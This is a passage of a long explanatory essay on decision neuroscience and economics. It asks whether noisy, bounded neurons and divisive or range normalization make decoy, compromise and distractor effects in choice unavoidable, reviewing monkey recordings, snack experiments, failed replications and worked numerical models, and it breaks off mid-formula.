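# Whether Efficient Neural Representation Makes Context-Dependent Choice Unavoidable

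## The claim and the terms it uses

A choice is context-dependent when the preference between two options depends on which other options are present or on how the choice is presented. Standard economic theory treats this as a mistake: someone who prefers tea to coffee should still prefer tea when cocoa is also available. People and animals nevertheless choose this way, and some neuroscientists attribute it to the limits of neurons, which are noisy and can fire only so fast. On their account, these limits force a brain to represent an option's value relative to the other options available, so its preferences shift when those options change. If limited capacity alone were enough to cause this shift, artificial networks would probably not have stable preferences either, since they also have limits.

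The standard demonstration is a marketing study by Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, in which 153 business students chose among products that differed on two attributes. In one problem, the first beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100 from a blind taste test, the second cost $2.60 and was rated 70, and the third cost $3.00 and was also rated 70. Students had no reason to buy the third beer, since the second was just as good and cheaper, and they picked options of this kind only about 2% of the time. Yet adding such an option changed how they chose between the other two. With cars, which differed in ride quality and fuel economy, 44% of students chose car A when the only alternative was car B, and 66% chose it when a third car, plainly worse than A, was added. The average gain across six kinds of product was about 9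 percentage points, ranging from 2 for lotteries to 16 for television sets.

The menu is the set of options in one choice. The decoy is the useless third option, the target is the option it helps, and the competitor is the target's rival. A decoy must be worse than the target on at least one attribute and better on none, so it can tie on the other, as with the two beers rated 70. It must also beat the competitor on at least one attribute, as the $3.00 beer beats the $1.80 beer on quality. The attraction effect is the rise in the target's share.

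The original data are messier than the textbook version. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share among these same students was 53% without a decoy and 56% with one. Huber and colleagues attributed the small difference to students repeating their earlier answers. The effect also depended on where the decoy was placed. Decoys that widened the range of the attribute on which the target was weak raised its share by 13 points, while decoys that only added a level to the attribute on which it was strong raised it by 4, which was not statistically significant. This difference seems to support theories in which the range of values on the menu sets the scale, including several neural theories. But widening the range further did not increase the target's share any more, and the three researchers concluded that range could not be the whole explanation.

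### Two more effects and two rules

The similarity effect is the tendency of a new option to draw choices mainly from the options most like it. *A unifying Bayesian account of contextual effects in value-based choice* illustrates it with a high-quality, expensive car and a low-quality, cheap one that a buyer likes equally. When a second low-quality, cheap car becomes available, the buyer comes to prefer the expensive car to the first cheap one.

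The compromise effect occurs when adding a more extreme option makes an existing option the middle one and raises its share relative to its original rival. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Tversky and Simonson with cameras of low, medium and high price and quality. When people could choose only the low or medium camera, they split about evenly. When the high camera was added, about a quarter chose the low camera, half the medium and a quarter the high. The medium camera's share therefore went from about equal to the low camera's to about twice as large.

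All three effects break a rule called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. For any two menus M and N that both contain A and B, the rule is

P(A | M) / P(B | M) = P(A | N) / P(B | N)

where P(A | M) is the probability of choosing A from menu M. The odds of A over B are the same in every menu. The psychologist Duncan Luce, as Rodríguez recounts in notes on the subject, started from this requirement in 1959 and derived a formula for choice probabilities from it: give each option a positive score V, and its probability is its own score divided by the sum of the scores on the menu.

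Regularity is a weaker condition than IIA. It requires that adding an option never raise the probability of choosing an option already there, so P(A | N) ≤ P(A | M) whenever N is M plus something extra. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, point out that any violation of regularity also violates IIA, but not the reverse. If A's share goes up, some other original option's share must go down, which changes the odds between the two. Luce wrote in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted, but the discovery of the attraction effect contradicted it five years later.

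Some departures from IIA undermine the idea of a stable preference more than others. In the mildest, the odds between A and B change but their order does not. A failure of regularity, where adding an option raises the share of an existing one, is more serious. The most serious is a reversal, where A is chosen more often than B from one menu and less often from the other. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* shows that a reversal rules out Luce's formula and any other model in which each option has one fixed number that raises its own probability and lowers the probability of every other option. In such models, a new option cannot change the order of the old ones. The car result includes both a failure of regularity and a reversal, since Car A's share rose, its odds against B went from about 0.8 to at least 1.9, and it moved from behind B to ahead.

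### When breaking the rule is reasonable

Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* works through an example using a standard model that obeys IIA. A town's commuters can drive or take a blue bus. Both take equally long, so the model predicts that half the commuters choose each. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its color. All three options have the same score, so the model now predicts that a third of the commuters choose each. This means a third of the drivers would switch to a bus, even though the new bus differs from the old one only in color.

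The sensible forecast is a half for the car and a quarter for each bus. The odds of car over blue bus then go from 1:1 to 2:1, so IIA fails. It ought to fail, since nobody's opinion of cars or buses has changed. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, adds that the equal-thirds answer would be reasonable if the extra bus shortened waiting times or added seats. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model without it. Even the order of the options can change without anyone's opinion changing. If the blue bus leads the car 55 to 45 and a red bus then takes half its riders, the blue bus falls behind the car.

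In both the bus forecast and the camera experiment, the shares are a half, a quarter and a quarter, and the odds move from 1:1 to 2:1. But the red bus took its riders from the otherwise identical bus, whereas the expensive camera's share came, on balance, entirely from the cheap camera, the one least like it. To tell harmless failures of IIA from puzzling ones, one therefore has to check which option lost share.

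Regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen, is a better dividing line. In a random utility model, each option has a score plus random noise, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. The noise can be correlated, so that someone who likes the blue bus today also likes the red one, which solves the bus problem. But as long as the existing options keep their scores and noise, adding another can never turn a loss for one of them into a win. So no model of this kind can produce an attraction effect that violates regularity, however the noise is correlated.

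People can also have sensible reasons to break regularity, but only if the menu itself matters to them. Huber and colleagues repeat two examples from Corbin and Marley. A woman in a small town does not want a hat that somebody else could buy, so adding a duplicate of one hat makes her more likely to choose the other. A diner who avoids the most expensive dish becomes willing to order it once the restaurant adds a more expensive one.

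A more common reason is that the menu gives the chooser information. This happens when the chooser does not know what the attributes are worth and the options are a fair guide to the market or to the opinions of whoever assembled them. A first-time camera buyer who sees a very expensive model learns that prices go that high and that the middle one is ordinary. By contrast, a monkey that has drunk two juices thousands of times learns nothing about them from the appearance of a third. I suspect the beer problem is somewhere in between for most readers as well as most students, because beer prices are familiar but few people know whether 20 points on a taste scale is a lot. Evidence for a neural explanation is clearest when the options are familiar, because the chooser then has little to infer from the menu.

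### From neural limits to choice

A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Its firing rate cannot go below zero or above some maximum, and the same input produces a slightly different number of spikes each time. If, for illustration, the maximum is 100 spikes a second and noise hides any difference smaller than 10, the neuron has about ten usable levels. If those levels have to cover the value of everything from a candy bar to a car, all candy bars fall on the same level. The neuron can distinguish a good candy bar from a mediocre one if the levels cover only candy bars, but then a car's value is outside its range.

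Efficient coding is the hypothesis that neurons use their limited signalling range to convey as much useful information as possible. Glimcher, in *Efficiently irrational* (2022), traces it to work by Attneave and Barlow in the 1950s and 1960s and splits it into two operations, removing redundancy in the input and then giving more of the signalling range to likely inputs. For a single quantity, the best response curve follows the cumulative distribution, so it is steep where values are common and flat where they are rare. In Glimcher's example, rewards range from 0 to 50. When a neuron fires at half its maximum rate, the reward is between 13 and 17 if the neuron has this fitted curve, but could be anywhere from 20 to 43 if its response is a straight line. The fitted curve represents rare values less precisely.

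Greater overall precision would take a lot more energy. The brain uses about 400 of the roughly 2,000 kilocalories a person eats in a day, and Glimcher estimates that a brain with ten times the precision and capacity would need another 3,600. That estimate assumes that energy use rises in proportion to precision, but it seems safe to say that more precision would require more energy.

The argument that context-dependent choice is inevitable then has three steps:

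1. Neurons have a bounded firing range and noise.
2. The efficient code under those limits adapts to the options at hand.
3. Choice reads that code without undoing the adaptation.

Nobody disputes the limits on neurons, but the claim about adaptation needs more than efficient coding alone. A response curve fitted once to a lifetime of rewards would be efficient in Glimcher's sense, yet it would be the same for every menu. Adapting to the menu helps only if the menu (or the last few minutes) carries information about which values need to be distinguished. It often does, since snacks tend to be offered with other snacks, but that is a fact about the environment and does not follow from the limits on neurons.

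The claim about choice concerns the readout, the later stage that turns encoded values into a decision. If the readout has access to the current scale, it can correct for it, as a map reader checks whether an inch stands for one mile or ten. Even an uncorrected scale may have little effect. Louie, Glimcher and Webb (2015), in *Adaptive neural coding*, note that when the same scaling applies to the whole value of every option, it changes the gaps between the options' average firing rates but not their ranking. If more noise enters afterwards, a smaller gap means that the worse of two options wins more often. This is the mildest departure from IIA, because the odds change but the order does not. Glimcher grants in a list of open questions that the basic model cannot produce a clear reversal of preference, which requires either two successive stages of scaling or separate scaling of each attribute.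 The simple version of the argument therefore does not explain the car result with which the subject began.

### What "unavoidable" can mean

In the strongest sense of "unavoidable", context-dependent choice follows from the limit itself, so any chooser with a bounded range and noise must show it, whatever its design. A single counterexample would refute this claim. In a weaker sense, context-dependent choice is the best policy given the limit, and a chooser could avoid it only by making more errors or using more energy. Whether it is the best policy depends on how much errors and energy use harm the chooser, the mix of choices it faces, and how its performance is judged. People also sometimes call context-dependent choice unavoidable when it is merely common among the creatures studied so far, which is not enough to predict how a machine with a different design would choose.

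The strong view belongs mainly to Kenway Louie and Paul Glimcher, neuroscientists at New York University, whose own wording moves between these senses. Louie and colleagues observe that similar effects occur in insects, birds and monkeys, and infer that context dependence "may be intrinsic to biological decision-making mechanisms". That argument rests on how common the effect is, but Rath and colleagues list slime moulds, which have no neurons, among the species reported to show the attraction effect. By 2022 Glimcher had gone further, writing that efficient codes of the normalizing type "unavoidably yield irrational choice behavior". Yet the same article argues for treating inconsistency as a trade-off between the benefit of precision and the resources it requires, rather than as a defect that evolution failed to remove. Such a trade-off would make inconsistency part of a best policy. The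 word "unavoidably" applies only once the brain has adopted the code, which leaves open whether the limits forced the brain to adopt it and whether the readout must use the coded values without correcting them.

Those are separate questions, and different evidence bears on each. Proofs about limited information address whether a bound on capacity forces a code to depend on the menu. Recordings from monkeys can show whether value signals adapt, and whether choices change when the signals do. Researchers can change the architecture and training of artificial networks, including language models, and see whether context dependence goes away. Louie and Glimcher's candidate for the adapting code is divisive normalization, which divides each option's signal by a constant plus the summed value of the options on the menu.

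## Divisive normalization and the effect of a third option

Heeger proposed the formula for divisive normalization in 1992 to explain why a neuron in the visual cortex responds less to its preferred stimulus when other stimuli are present. Researchers have since found that it also describes neurons involved in hearing and smell, in species from flies to primates. Coding things relative to their surroundings lets one system work in very different conditions. Webb, Glimcher and Louie, in *The Normalization of Consumer Valuations*, give the example of a newspaper, which looks like black type on white paper in both a dark room and bright sunlight, even though it may reflect orders of magnitude more light in the sun.

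### Recordings from monkeys

Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, looked for the same computation in neurons that help monkeys choose between rewards. They recorded from the lateral intraparietal cortex, an area that helps select where the eyes move next. Each neuron there responds to one region of the visual field, and fires more when looking at that region would earn a larger reward. In one experiment, two targets appeared on a screen. The researchers fixed the water reward for looking at the target in the neuron's region and varied the reward for the other target. The neurons fired less as the other target became more valuable, whereas a neuron that encoded only the value of its own target would have fired at a constant rate.

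In another experiment, the monkeys saw one, two or three targets worth different amounts of water, and the researchers compared several formulas for how the targets' values determine a neuron's firing. The best fit was

R_i = K V_i / (s + Σ_j V_j)

where R_i is the response to option i, V_i is that option's value, and the sum runs over every option on the menu, including i itself. K is the maximum response, and s is a constant that sets how quickly responses level off as values rise. This formula did better than a linear one or one that used the difference in value, according to Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2013) in *Rationalizing Context-Dependent Preferences*.

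These neurons represent possible eye movements, so the recordings show that the menu affects the signals a monkey uses to compare actions. It is less clear whether the menu also affects the brain's earlier estimate of what each reward is worth. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, a 2023 study, calls the neural evidence for divisive normalization in the brain's valuation system scant. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* does provide some, from recordings in a reward-related area at the front of the monkey brain. The formula fitted those neurons well when the monkeys chose freely between two lotteries, but poorly when only one of the two options could pay out. The neurons therefore seem to normalize mainly when there is a real choice to make. Their maximum firing rate was presumably the same in both tasks, and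 if so, a bounded firing range cannot be the whole reason they normalize.

### A worked example

Suppose K is 100, s is 50, and a monkey is choosing between option A, worth 60, and option B, worth 50. The divisor is 50 + 60 + 50 = 160, so the response to A is 100 × 60 / 160 = 37.5 and the response to B is 31.25. Adding option C, worth 40, raises the divisor to 200. The responses to A and B fall to 30 and 25, and the response to C is 20.

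| | A and B only | C added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divisor | 160 | 200 |
| Response to A | 37.5 | 30 |
| Response to B | 31.25 | 25 |
| Ratio of A to B | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Gap between A and B | 6.25 | 5 |
| A beats B, late noise of 5 | 81% | 76% |
| A beats B, early noise of 8 | 81% | 81% |

The ratio stays at 1.2 because A and B share a divisor, which is also why their order never changes.

The smaller gap matters only because choice is noisy, as Dean (2022) notes in *Choice Set Effects*, a set of economics lecture slides. Late noise is random error that enters after the division, when the brain compares the responses. Suppose this noise is normally distributed and independent across options, with a standard deviation of 5 for each. The difference between two responses then has a standard deviation of 5√2, or about 7.07. With only A and B on the menu, the probability that A beats B is Φ(6.25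 / 7.07), or about 81%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Adding C lowers that probability to Φ(5 / 7.07), or about 76%.

When all three options compete, A wins about 73% of the time, B 22% and C 5%. B's share was 19% without C, so adding an option has made an existing one more likely to be chosen, which violates regularity. Webb and colleagues (2013) prove that normalization can also violate regularity with another common noise distribution. A single shared divisor can therefore do more than change the odds between A and B, although it cannot make B overtake A.

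Early noise is added to the values before the division. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 8. On one trial, A's value might come out as 55 and B's as 58. Dividing both by the same number keeps B's higher, so the monkey picks B whether the divisor is 160 or 200. The monkey picks A when A's noisy value is higher, which happens with probability Φ(10 / (8√2)), again about 81%. Adding C does not change this probability, because it shrinks the gap between the responses and the noise by the same proportion.

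### When dividing by a total is harmless

Softmax, the formula that artificial networks commonly use to turn scores into probabilities, is itself a divisive normalization:

P_i = exp(v_i) / Σ_j exp(v_j)

Softmax is the firing-rate formula with K equal to 1, s equal to 0, and exp(v_i) in place of V_i. The odds of choosing A over B are exp(v_A − v_B), which doesn't depend on any other option, so softmax satisfies IIA exactly. Luce's formula does too. If the monkey in the example chose each option with probability proportional to its response, A would get about 55% of the choices that went to A or B, with or without C.

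IIA fails when the normalized responses go on to a second stage that depends on the difference between them, such as softmax. Dividing the responses by 5 and applying softmax gives odds of A over B of exp(1.25), or about 3.5 to 1, without C and exp(1), or about 2.7 to 1, with C. Webb and colleagues prove that this drop happens in general, and that the odds keep falling as the third option becomes more valuable. Whether a network that normalizes its values violates IIA therefore depends on what it does with the normalized values.

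They also show that normalization is mathematically equivalent to a change in the noise. Responses of 30 and 25 with noise of 5 produce the same choices as values of 60 and 50 with noise of 10. Without C, the equivalent noise is 8. On this description, adding C leaves the values of A and B unchanged but makes the chooser less accurate. We cannot tell the two descriptions apart from choices alone, so it seems a stretch to call the result a change in preference.

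Other ways of adapting to the menu predict the opposite effect. A range code divides each value by the difference between the best and worst options available. With A at 60, B at 50 and C at 20, the range is 40, and the gap between A and B is a quarter of it. If C rises to 40, the range falls to 20, so the same gap is half of it and A should be chosen over B more often. Webb and colleagues object that this code is not bounded, because the scaled values grow without limit as the options become more alike. That may rule out the simplest range code. Still, the idea that neurons adapt to the menu does not by itself predict whether a better third option makes choices worse or better, and whether normalization is the efficient code is a separate question.

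### The snack experiments

A distractor effect is a change in how reliably someone chooses the better of two target options as the value of a third option varies. The effect is negative if a more valuable third option makes these choices less reliable, as normalization with late noise predicts. In 2013, Louie, Khaw and Glimcher reported effects consistent with normalization in both monkeys and people.

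Webb and colleagues describe the human experiment in detail. Forty people, who were asked to fast for four hours beforehand, bid between $0 and $4 on each of 30 snacks. The auction rules gave them a reason to bid what each snack was worth to them. They bid on each snack twice, and the two sets of bids had a correlation of 0.91. Each person's ten favorite snacks became the targets, and ten of the other twenty became the distractors. Everyone then made 250 choices, each from a different menu of two targets and a distractor. At the end, the experimenters picked one trial at random and carried it out. Participants had to stay for another hour and could eat only a snack they had obtained in the experiment.

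The researchers left out the few trials in which people chose the distractor. They sorted the rest by the distractor's value relative to the average of the two targets, and estimated the probability of choosing the better target when the targets differed by an average amount. This probability fell from 0.67 to 0.57 as the distractor became more valuable, but recovered when the distractor was nearly as good as the targets. Normalization with normally distributed late noise predicts this U-shape. Once the third option is good enough to be chosen often, it takes more choices from the second-best option than from the best one.

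In a second experiment with different people, Webb and colleagues varied the number of snacks on the menu. The probability of choosing the best snack fell by as much as 20% for the largest menus. The model they had fitted to the first experiment predicted these choices better than a standard random utility model or a range model, even though they fitted those two models to the new data. This is good evidence that the normalization formula captures something about how accuracy falls as menus grow, but weaker evidence about the cause, since people may also look less carefully at each snack when there are more of them.

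### A failed replication

In *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives*, Gluth, Kern, Kortmann and Vitali (2020) then tried to replicate the main result. Louie gave them the original materials and approved their plan, which they registered in advance. They found no distractor effect among 102 people in a direct replication, or among 37 people in a second experiment that tracked eye movements. The distractor's value had an average regression coefficient of −0.01 in the first experiment and −0.02 in the second, compared with about 1.1 for the value of the better target. In the second experiment, the data were 158 times as likely if the distractor had no effect as if it had one. The normalization model explained choices significantly better than a model without normalization for only 2 of the 37 people.

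A null result could mean that the test was too weak, so Gluth and colleagues simulated their replication with and without normalization. When the simulations included normalization at the strength they assumed, their tests detected it about 85% of the time.

They also found a problem with the original measure of distractor value, which divides the distractor's value by the average value of the targets. Suppose the distractor is worth $1 and both targets are worth more. If the distractor is worth 80% of the targets' average, the targets add up to $2.50 and must be less than 50 cents apart. If it is worth 40%, they add up to $5 and can be almost $3 apart. High scores on this measure therefore tend to occur when the targets are close in value, which makes the choice harder. In simulations without any normalization, comparing high and low scores still produced a significant result 27% of the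 time.

This does not fully explain the drop from 0.67 to 0.57, which is an estimate for targets a fixed distance apart. But that estimate pooled everyone's choices as if they came from one person, and Gluth and colleagues found that pooling can also mislead. One participant, whom they had excluded, valued all but two of the distractors at zero and chose the better target 95% of the time. Adding this person back to the pooled data was enough to create a significant negative effect on the original measure. When they repeated the original pooled analysis without that person, accuracy did not depend on the distractor.

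Webb, Glimcher and Louie replied in the same journal that normalization does influence such decisions. The exchange that followed was partly about the weight on the summed value in the divisor. Normalization requires this weight to be positive, but a model that excludes negative weights will tend to produce a positive average estimate even when the data are pure noise. When negative weights were allowed, very few people in the eye-tracking experiment had a positive one. On the present evidence, the average effect in snack choices is probably much smaller than the original ten percentage points and may be zero.

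Gluth and colleagues instead attribute the third option's influence to attention. In their eye-tracking experiment, people looked more at valuable distractors, which partly explained why they chose the best of all three snacks less often. This drop includes trials in which they chose the distractor, so it does not violate IIA. An earlier study, *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making*, found that people were more likely to look first at a valuable option, even after controlling for which option they eventually chose. This makes it less likely that they were just looking at what they already meant to pick. If attention is the cause, a third option can affect a decision without changing how neurons scale value.

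### Distractors that seem to help

Chau and colleagues had meanwhile found the opposite effect. In their task, each gamble was shown as a bar whose color and angle indicated the size of the reward and the chance of getting it. People had 1.5 seconds to choose, and a tenth of a second after the bars appeared, a colored frame showed that one gamble was unavailable. The more valuable this gamble was, the more reliably people chose the better of the other two, especially when those two were close in value.

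Chau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* that positive and negative effects can both be real and occur in different kinds of choices. They simulated a network in which three groups of neurons, one for each option, compete through a shared group of inhibitory neurons, and it produced a positive effect. This effect should dominate when the two available options are close in value, and the negative effect of normalization should dominate when they are far apart.

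The task included 150 trials with a distractor and 150 without one, using the same pairs of available gambles. Cao and Tsetsos (2022), in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, reanalyzed data from 144 people who had done this task in five earlier experiments. They took the distractor's value from each three-option trial and used it to predict choices in the matching two-option trials. The positive effect was the same size whether or not the distractor was on the screen, and it depended to the same degree on how hard the choice was.

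Cao and Tsetsos traced this to how people evaluated the gambles. The earlier analyses assumed that people multiplied the reward by its probability, but a model in which they added the two fit most choices better. For example, a 90% and an 80% chance of £1 differ in expected value by 10 pence, and so do a 50% and a 30% chance of £0.50. Someone who adds would find the second choice easier, because the probabilities differ by 20 percentage points rather than 10. Everyone in the original study saw the same set of trials, in which the more valuable distractors happened to appear with pairs that were easier for people who add.

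When Cao and Tsetsos measured value by adding, the positive effect disappeared and a modest negative one took its place. The evidence for the negative effect was weak, with p-values of 0.024 on one measure and 0.065 on another, before correction for multiple tests. The effect also may not reflect normalization. The same data contained clear attraction effects, which were stronger around the better gamble, so inferior distractors raised accuracy on average. A model that produces attraction effects without normalizing overall value reproduced the negative effect.

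The 2023 study *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* offers some evidence that the parietal cortex is involved in negative effects when they occur. This fits with the monkey recordings, although the area could contribute to these effects without performing divisive normalization. The study also notes that researchers still disagree about whether a distractor makes decisions better or worse. Part of the confusion may come from mixing two kinds of context, as *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* points out. Options that people met earlier can distort the values they learn, while options in front of them can distort the choice itself. Only the second kind of distortion can explain an effect in a one-off choice between snacks.

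### Where the noise enters

The location of the noise could explain why the effect changes sign. *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* (2022), a lecture handout, asks whether anyone could observe the difference between a good response to noisy evidence (early noise) and a noisy response to accurate evidence (late noise). Early and late noise do lead to different predictions for choices with a third option.

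With late noise, normalization makes a better third option harmful, as in the example. With early noise, the divisor cancels, leaving a small positive effect. B's wins over A usually occur on trials where A's value comes out low. C also has a good chance of beating both on those trials, so it takes a larger proportion of B's wins than of A's. In the example with early noise of 8, raising C's value to 50 increases A's share of choices of A or B from 81% to almost 83%. *Distractor effects in decision making are related to the individual's style of integrating choice attributes* discusses a related explanation, in which the distractor's value sometimes comes out higher than the worse option's, making it clearer that the other option is better.

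Shen and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Louie and Glimcher, manipulated the two kinds of noise separately. They added early noise by making the options' values uncertain, and late noise by putting people under time pressure. A more valuable third option improved choices with early noise and worsened them with late noise, as normalization predicts.

This result is the best evidence so far that a shared divisor affects human choice, because the theory predicted both directions of the effect and the experimenters controlled the cause. The theory is harder to apply to the older studies. Chau's task had a 1.5-second limit, which should add late noise, but people also had to work out values from colors and angles, which should add early noise. Without measurements of both kinds of noise, the theory could explain either result after the fact.

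The third step in the argument for inevitability was that the brain chooses from the adapted code without undoing the adaptation. With a single shared divisor, undoing it doesn't change how often each option is chosen. Suppose C has raised the divisor to 200 and the readout multiplies the responses back up to correct for this. It recovers average values of 60 and 50, but it also doubles the late noise from 5 to 10, so A still beats B only 76% of the time. With early noise alone, the readout has nothing to correct, because the divisor never affected which option came out ahead. Knowing the scale would help the brain compare values encoded on different menus, but choosing from a single menu doesn't require that comparison.

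The third step now supports only a claim about reliability. If enough noise enters after the division, a valuable third option makes mistakes more common, and no later correction can remove them. The size of the effect depends on the amount of late noise, which no theorem about bounded firing rates in the argument so far determines. With late noise of 1 instead of 5, A would beat B more than 99.9% of the time on either menu. An artificial network that divided its scores by a shared total and then took the highest, with no noise, would choose A every time.

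## Deriving attraction and compromise from attribute normalization

A single shared divisor cannot explain why a useless third car made car A more popular than car B. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012) point out in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* that dividing every option's value by a common sum lowers the target and the competitor alike. If the two were equally attractive before the decoy was added, they remain so, whichever one it resembles. For the decoy to favor the target, the brain has to normalize each attribute separately before adding them up. The decoy can then change how much a gap in quality counts relative to a gap in price.

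Suppose each option has scores on two attributes, where higher is better and a point on either is worth the same. The target is (6, 4), the competitor is (4, 6) and the decoy is (5, 2). The target beats the decoy on both attributes, while the competitor beats the decoy only on the second.

Treating the attributes separately does not by itself produce the attraction effect, though. The most direct extension of the formula from the monkey recordings, leaving out its constant, divides each score by the menu's total on that attribute. Without the decoy, both totals are 10, and the target and competitor each get 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The decoy raises the totals to 15 and 12, so the target gets 6/15 + 4/12 = 0.733 and the competitor now scores higher, with 4/15 + 6/12 = 0.767. This happens because the decoy resembles the target, so it adds most to the total on the target's stronger attribute and shrinks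 the target's advantage there.

### Stretching each attribute to its range

Soltani and colleagues propose a different kind of scaling. In their model, a separate group of neurons encodes each attribute. The group does not respond below a threshold, its response stops rising above a saturation point, and in between it rises in a straight line. When a menu appears, the threshold and saturation point move to suit the lowest and highest scores on it. In the simplest version they move exactly to those scores, so the response to a score x is

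r(x) = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A second layer of neurons adds up the responses for each option, weighted by attribute, and a final stage turns the difference between the totals into a choice probability.

Without the decoy, both attributes range from 4 to 6. The target gets 1 on the first and 0 on the second, the competitor gets the reverse, and they tie. The decoy doesn't change the range of the first attribute, but it widens the second, which now runs from 2 to 6. The competitor still gets 1 on the second attribute, while the target's response rises from 0 to 0.5. The target now leads by 1.5 to 1 because its two-point disadvantage on the second attribute counts for half as much as its two-point advantage on the first.

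A worse decoy stretches the range further and should help the target more. Soltani and colleagues set a minimum slope for the response, since noise would otherwise hide the differences between options. This limit makes the effect level off for very distant decoys, which might explain why Huber and colleagues found no further gain when they widened the range again. A third option that beats the target, such as (7, 5), should have the opposite effect, because it stretches the range of the attribute on which the target is strong.

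Testing that last prediction requires an option that people would normally choose, so the researchers removed that option before the choice. Each of 21 male students at Caltech first chose between a 70% chance of $20 and a 30% chance of a larger prize, which showed how large the prize had to be for that student to like both gambles equally. The students then saw these two gambles and a third for eight seconds. One of the three vanished, and they had two seconds to choose between the others. The analysis used only the trials in which the third gamble vanished, which were two thirds of the total.

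A decoy worse than one of the gambles raised the preference for that gamble by 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a decoy better than the gamble lowered it by 0.05. Only decoys far from the original gambles had a detectable effect, and it was strong. An earlier model by Tversky and Simonson, in which people compare options in pairs, predicts that close decoys matter more. The data therefore fit range scaling better than that model, but they provide no evidence about neurons. The students did the task in a brain scanner, but Soltani and colleagues left out the scans because none of the models made predictions that scans could test.

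The scaling must be incomplete, because the students chose the risky gamble more often when its prize was larger. If scaling were complete and there were only two options, the better one on an attribute would always get the highest response and the worse one the lowest, so prizes of $30 and $80 would get the same response when the other prize is $20. Soltani and colleagues offer a version with an extra parameter for how complete the scaling is.

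The scaling must also be redone for each menu. Neurons that adapted over a hundred trials would already cover the range of all the gambles in the session, and a single decoy would hardly change it. Spitmaan, Horno and colleagues (2019), in *Combinations of low-level and high-level neural processes account for distinct patterns*, looked for this slow adaptation in 108 people. In one of two conditions, a fifth of the trials contained gambles with unusually large prizes and high probabilities, which should have disrupted the adaptation. Decoys had about the same effect in both conditions. The best of the 17 models they compared combined range scaling with an attention-like process that gives one attribute more weight depending on where the decoy is. Soltani, who proposed the range-scaling model, was one of these researchers and no longer relies on range scaling alone.

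### Comparing options two at a time

Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Normalization*, keep the division but apply it to one pair of options at a time. To value option x, the chooser takes each rival y on the menu and each attribute n, divides x's score by the sum of x's and y's scores, and adds up the results:

V(x) = Σ_n Σ_y x_n / (x_n + y_n)

Compared with each other, the target and competitor both score 6/10 + 4/10 = 1. Compared with the decoy, the target gains another 6/11 + 4/6 = 1.212 and the competitor another 4/9 + 6/8 = 1.194. The target's total is therefore higher, at 2.212 against 2.194, which is an attraction effect. It occurs because large leads count for less per point than small ones. On the second attribute, the competitor's lead over the decoy is twice the target's (4 points against 2) but counts for only one and a half times as much.

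Replacing the decoy with an extreme option, (8, 2), makes the target the middle one. The totals are then 2.095 for the target, 2.083 for the competitor and 1.821 for the extreme option, so the model also produces a compromise effect. The other ways of scaling the same scores do not:

| How each attribute is scaled | Target and competitor with decoy (5, 2) | Target and competitor with extreme option (8, 2) |
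| --- | --- | --- |
| Divided by the menu's total | 0.733 and 0.767 | 0.667 and 0.722 |
| Stretched to the menu's range | 1.500 and 1.000 | 1.000 and 1.000 |
| Pairwise | 2.212 and 2.194 | 2.095 and 2.083 |
| Pairwise, with a constant of 1 | 1.981 and 1.976 | 1.881 and 1.883 |
| Pairwise, with a constant of 2 | 1.795 and 1.797 | 1.708 and 1.719 |

The target and competitor tie under all five of these rules when they are the only options. Each rule encodes attributes relative to the menu, but which option the decoy helps depends on the rule.

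The pairwise margins are very small. On a menu of two, raising the target's first score from 6 to about 6.2 would help it as much as the decoy does. A softmax choice rule has to multiply the values by about 11 for a lead of 0.018 to raise the target's share against the competitor from 50% to 55%. Reproducing the car result from the same lead would take a multiplier of about 50. The chooser would then be so sensitive that raising the target's first score from 6 to 6.1 on a menu of two would increase its share from 50% to 60%. A worse decoy helps somewhat, since moving it to (5, 1) more than doubles the lead.

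The constant in the last two rows is the one in the divisor of the monkey formula. Landry and Webb leave it out of their basic model, then prove that restoring it reverses the attraction effect if the constant is large enough and the decoy is only modestly worse than the target. For the decoy at (5, 2), the attraction effect reverses when the constant is above about 1.6, and for the extreme option, the compromise effect reverses above about 0.74. Landry and Webb regard this as a strength, because the model then predicts that a decoy very close to the target takes choices from it, as in the similarity effect, and that the attraction effect is stronger for more valuable goods, whose scores are large relative to the constant. Huber and colleagues did find their largest effects for cars and televisions. But the theory can then predict effects of either sign, depending on a number that researchers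 have to estimate from the choices they want to explain.

### A map of decoy positions

Most experiments place the decoy in a few standard positions, and many models can fit so few points. Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, varied its position across the whole space of attributes. People first guessed the monthly rents of 250 houses from photographs. They then saw three of the houses with new rents and ranked the two best deals. Two of the houses, one cheap and modest and the other better but expensive, were equally good value by the person's own guesses. The third, the decoy, could come from any cell of a ten-by-ten grid of quality and price, including cells that made it the best deal. The researchers paid people more for choices that matched their earlier guesses.

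Among the 189 people in the analysis, attraction and compromise decoys shifted preferences by about 3% to 5%. Adding a third house that was better than one of the other two made people like the worse house less, as in the gambling experiment. The average similarity effect was not significant, and only 22% of people showed all three standard effects in the usual direction. People who showed a strong attraction effect also tended to show a strong compromise effect (correlation 0.72). A single pattern accounted for about 95% of the variation in the maps, which suggests that the effects have a common cause but doesn't identify it.

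Dumbalska and colleagues favor a model in which an S-shaped curve converts each score into a response. The curve is steepest at the menu's average on that attribute, shifted by a bias c:

u(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − average − c) / s))

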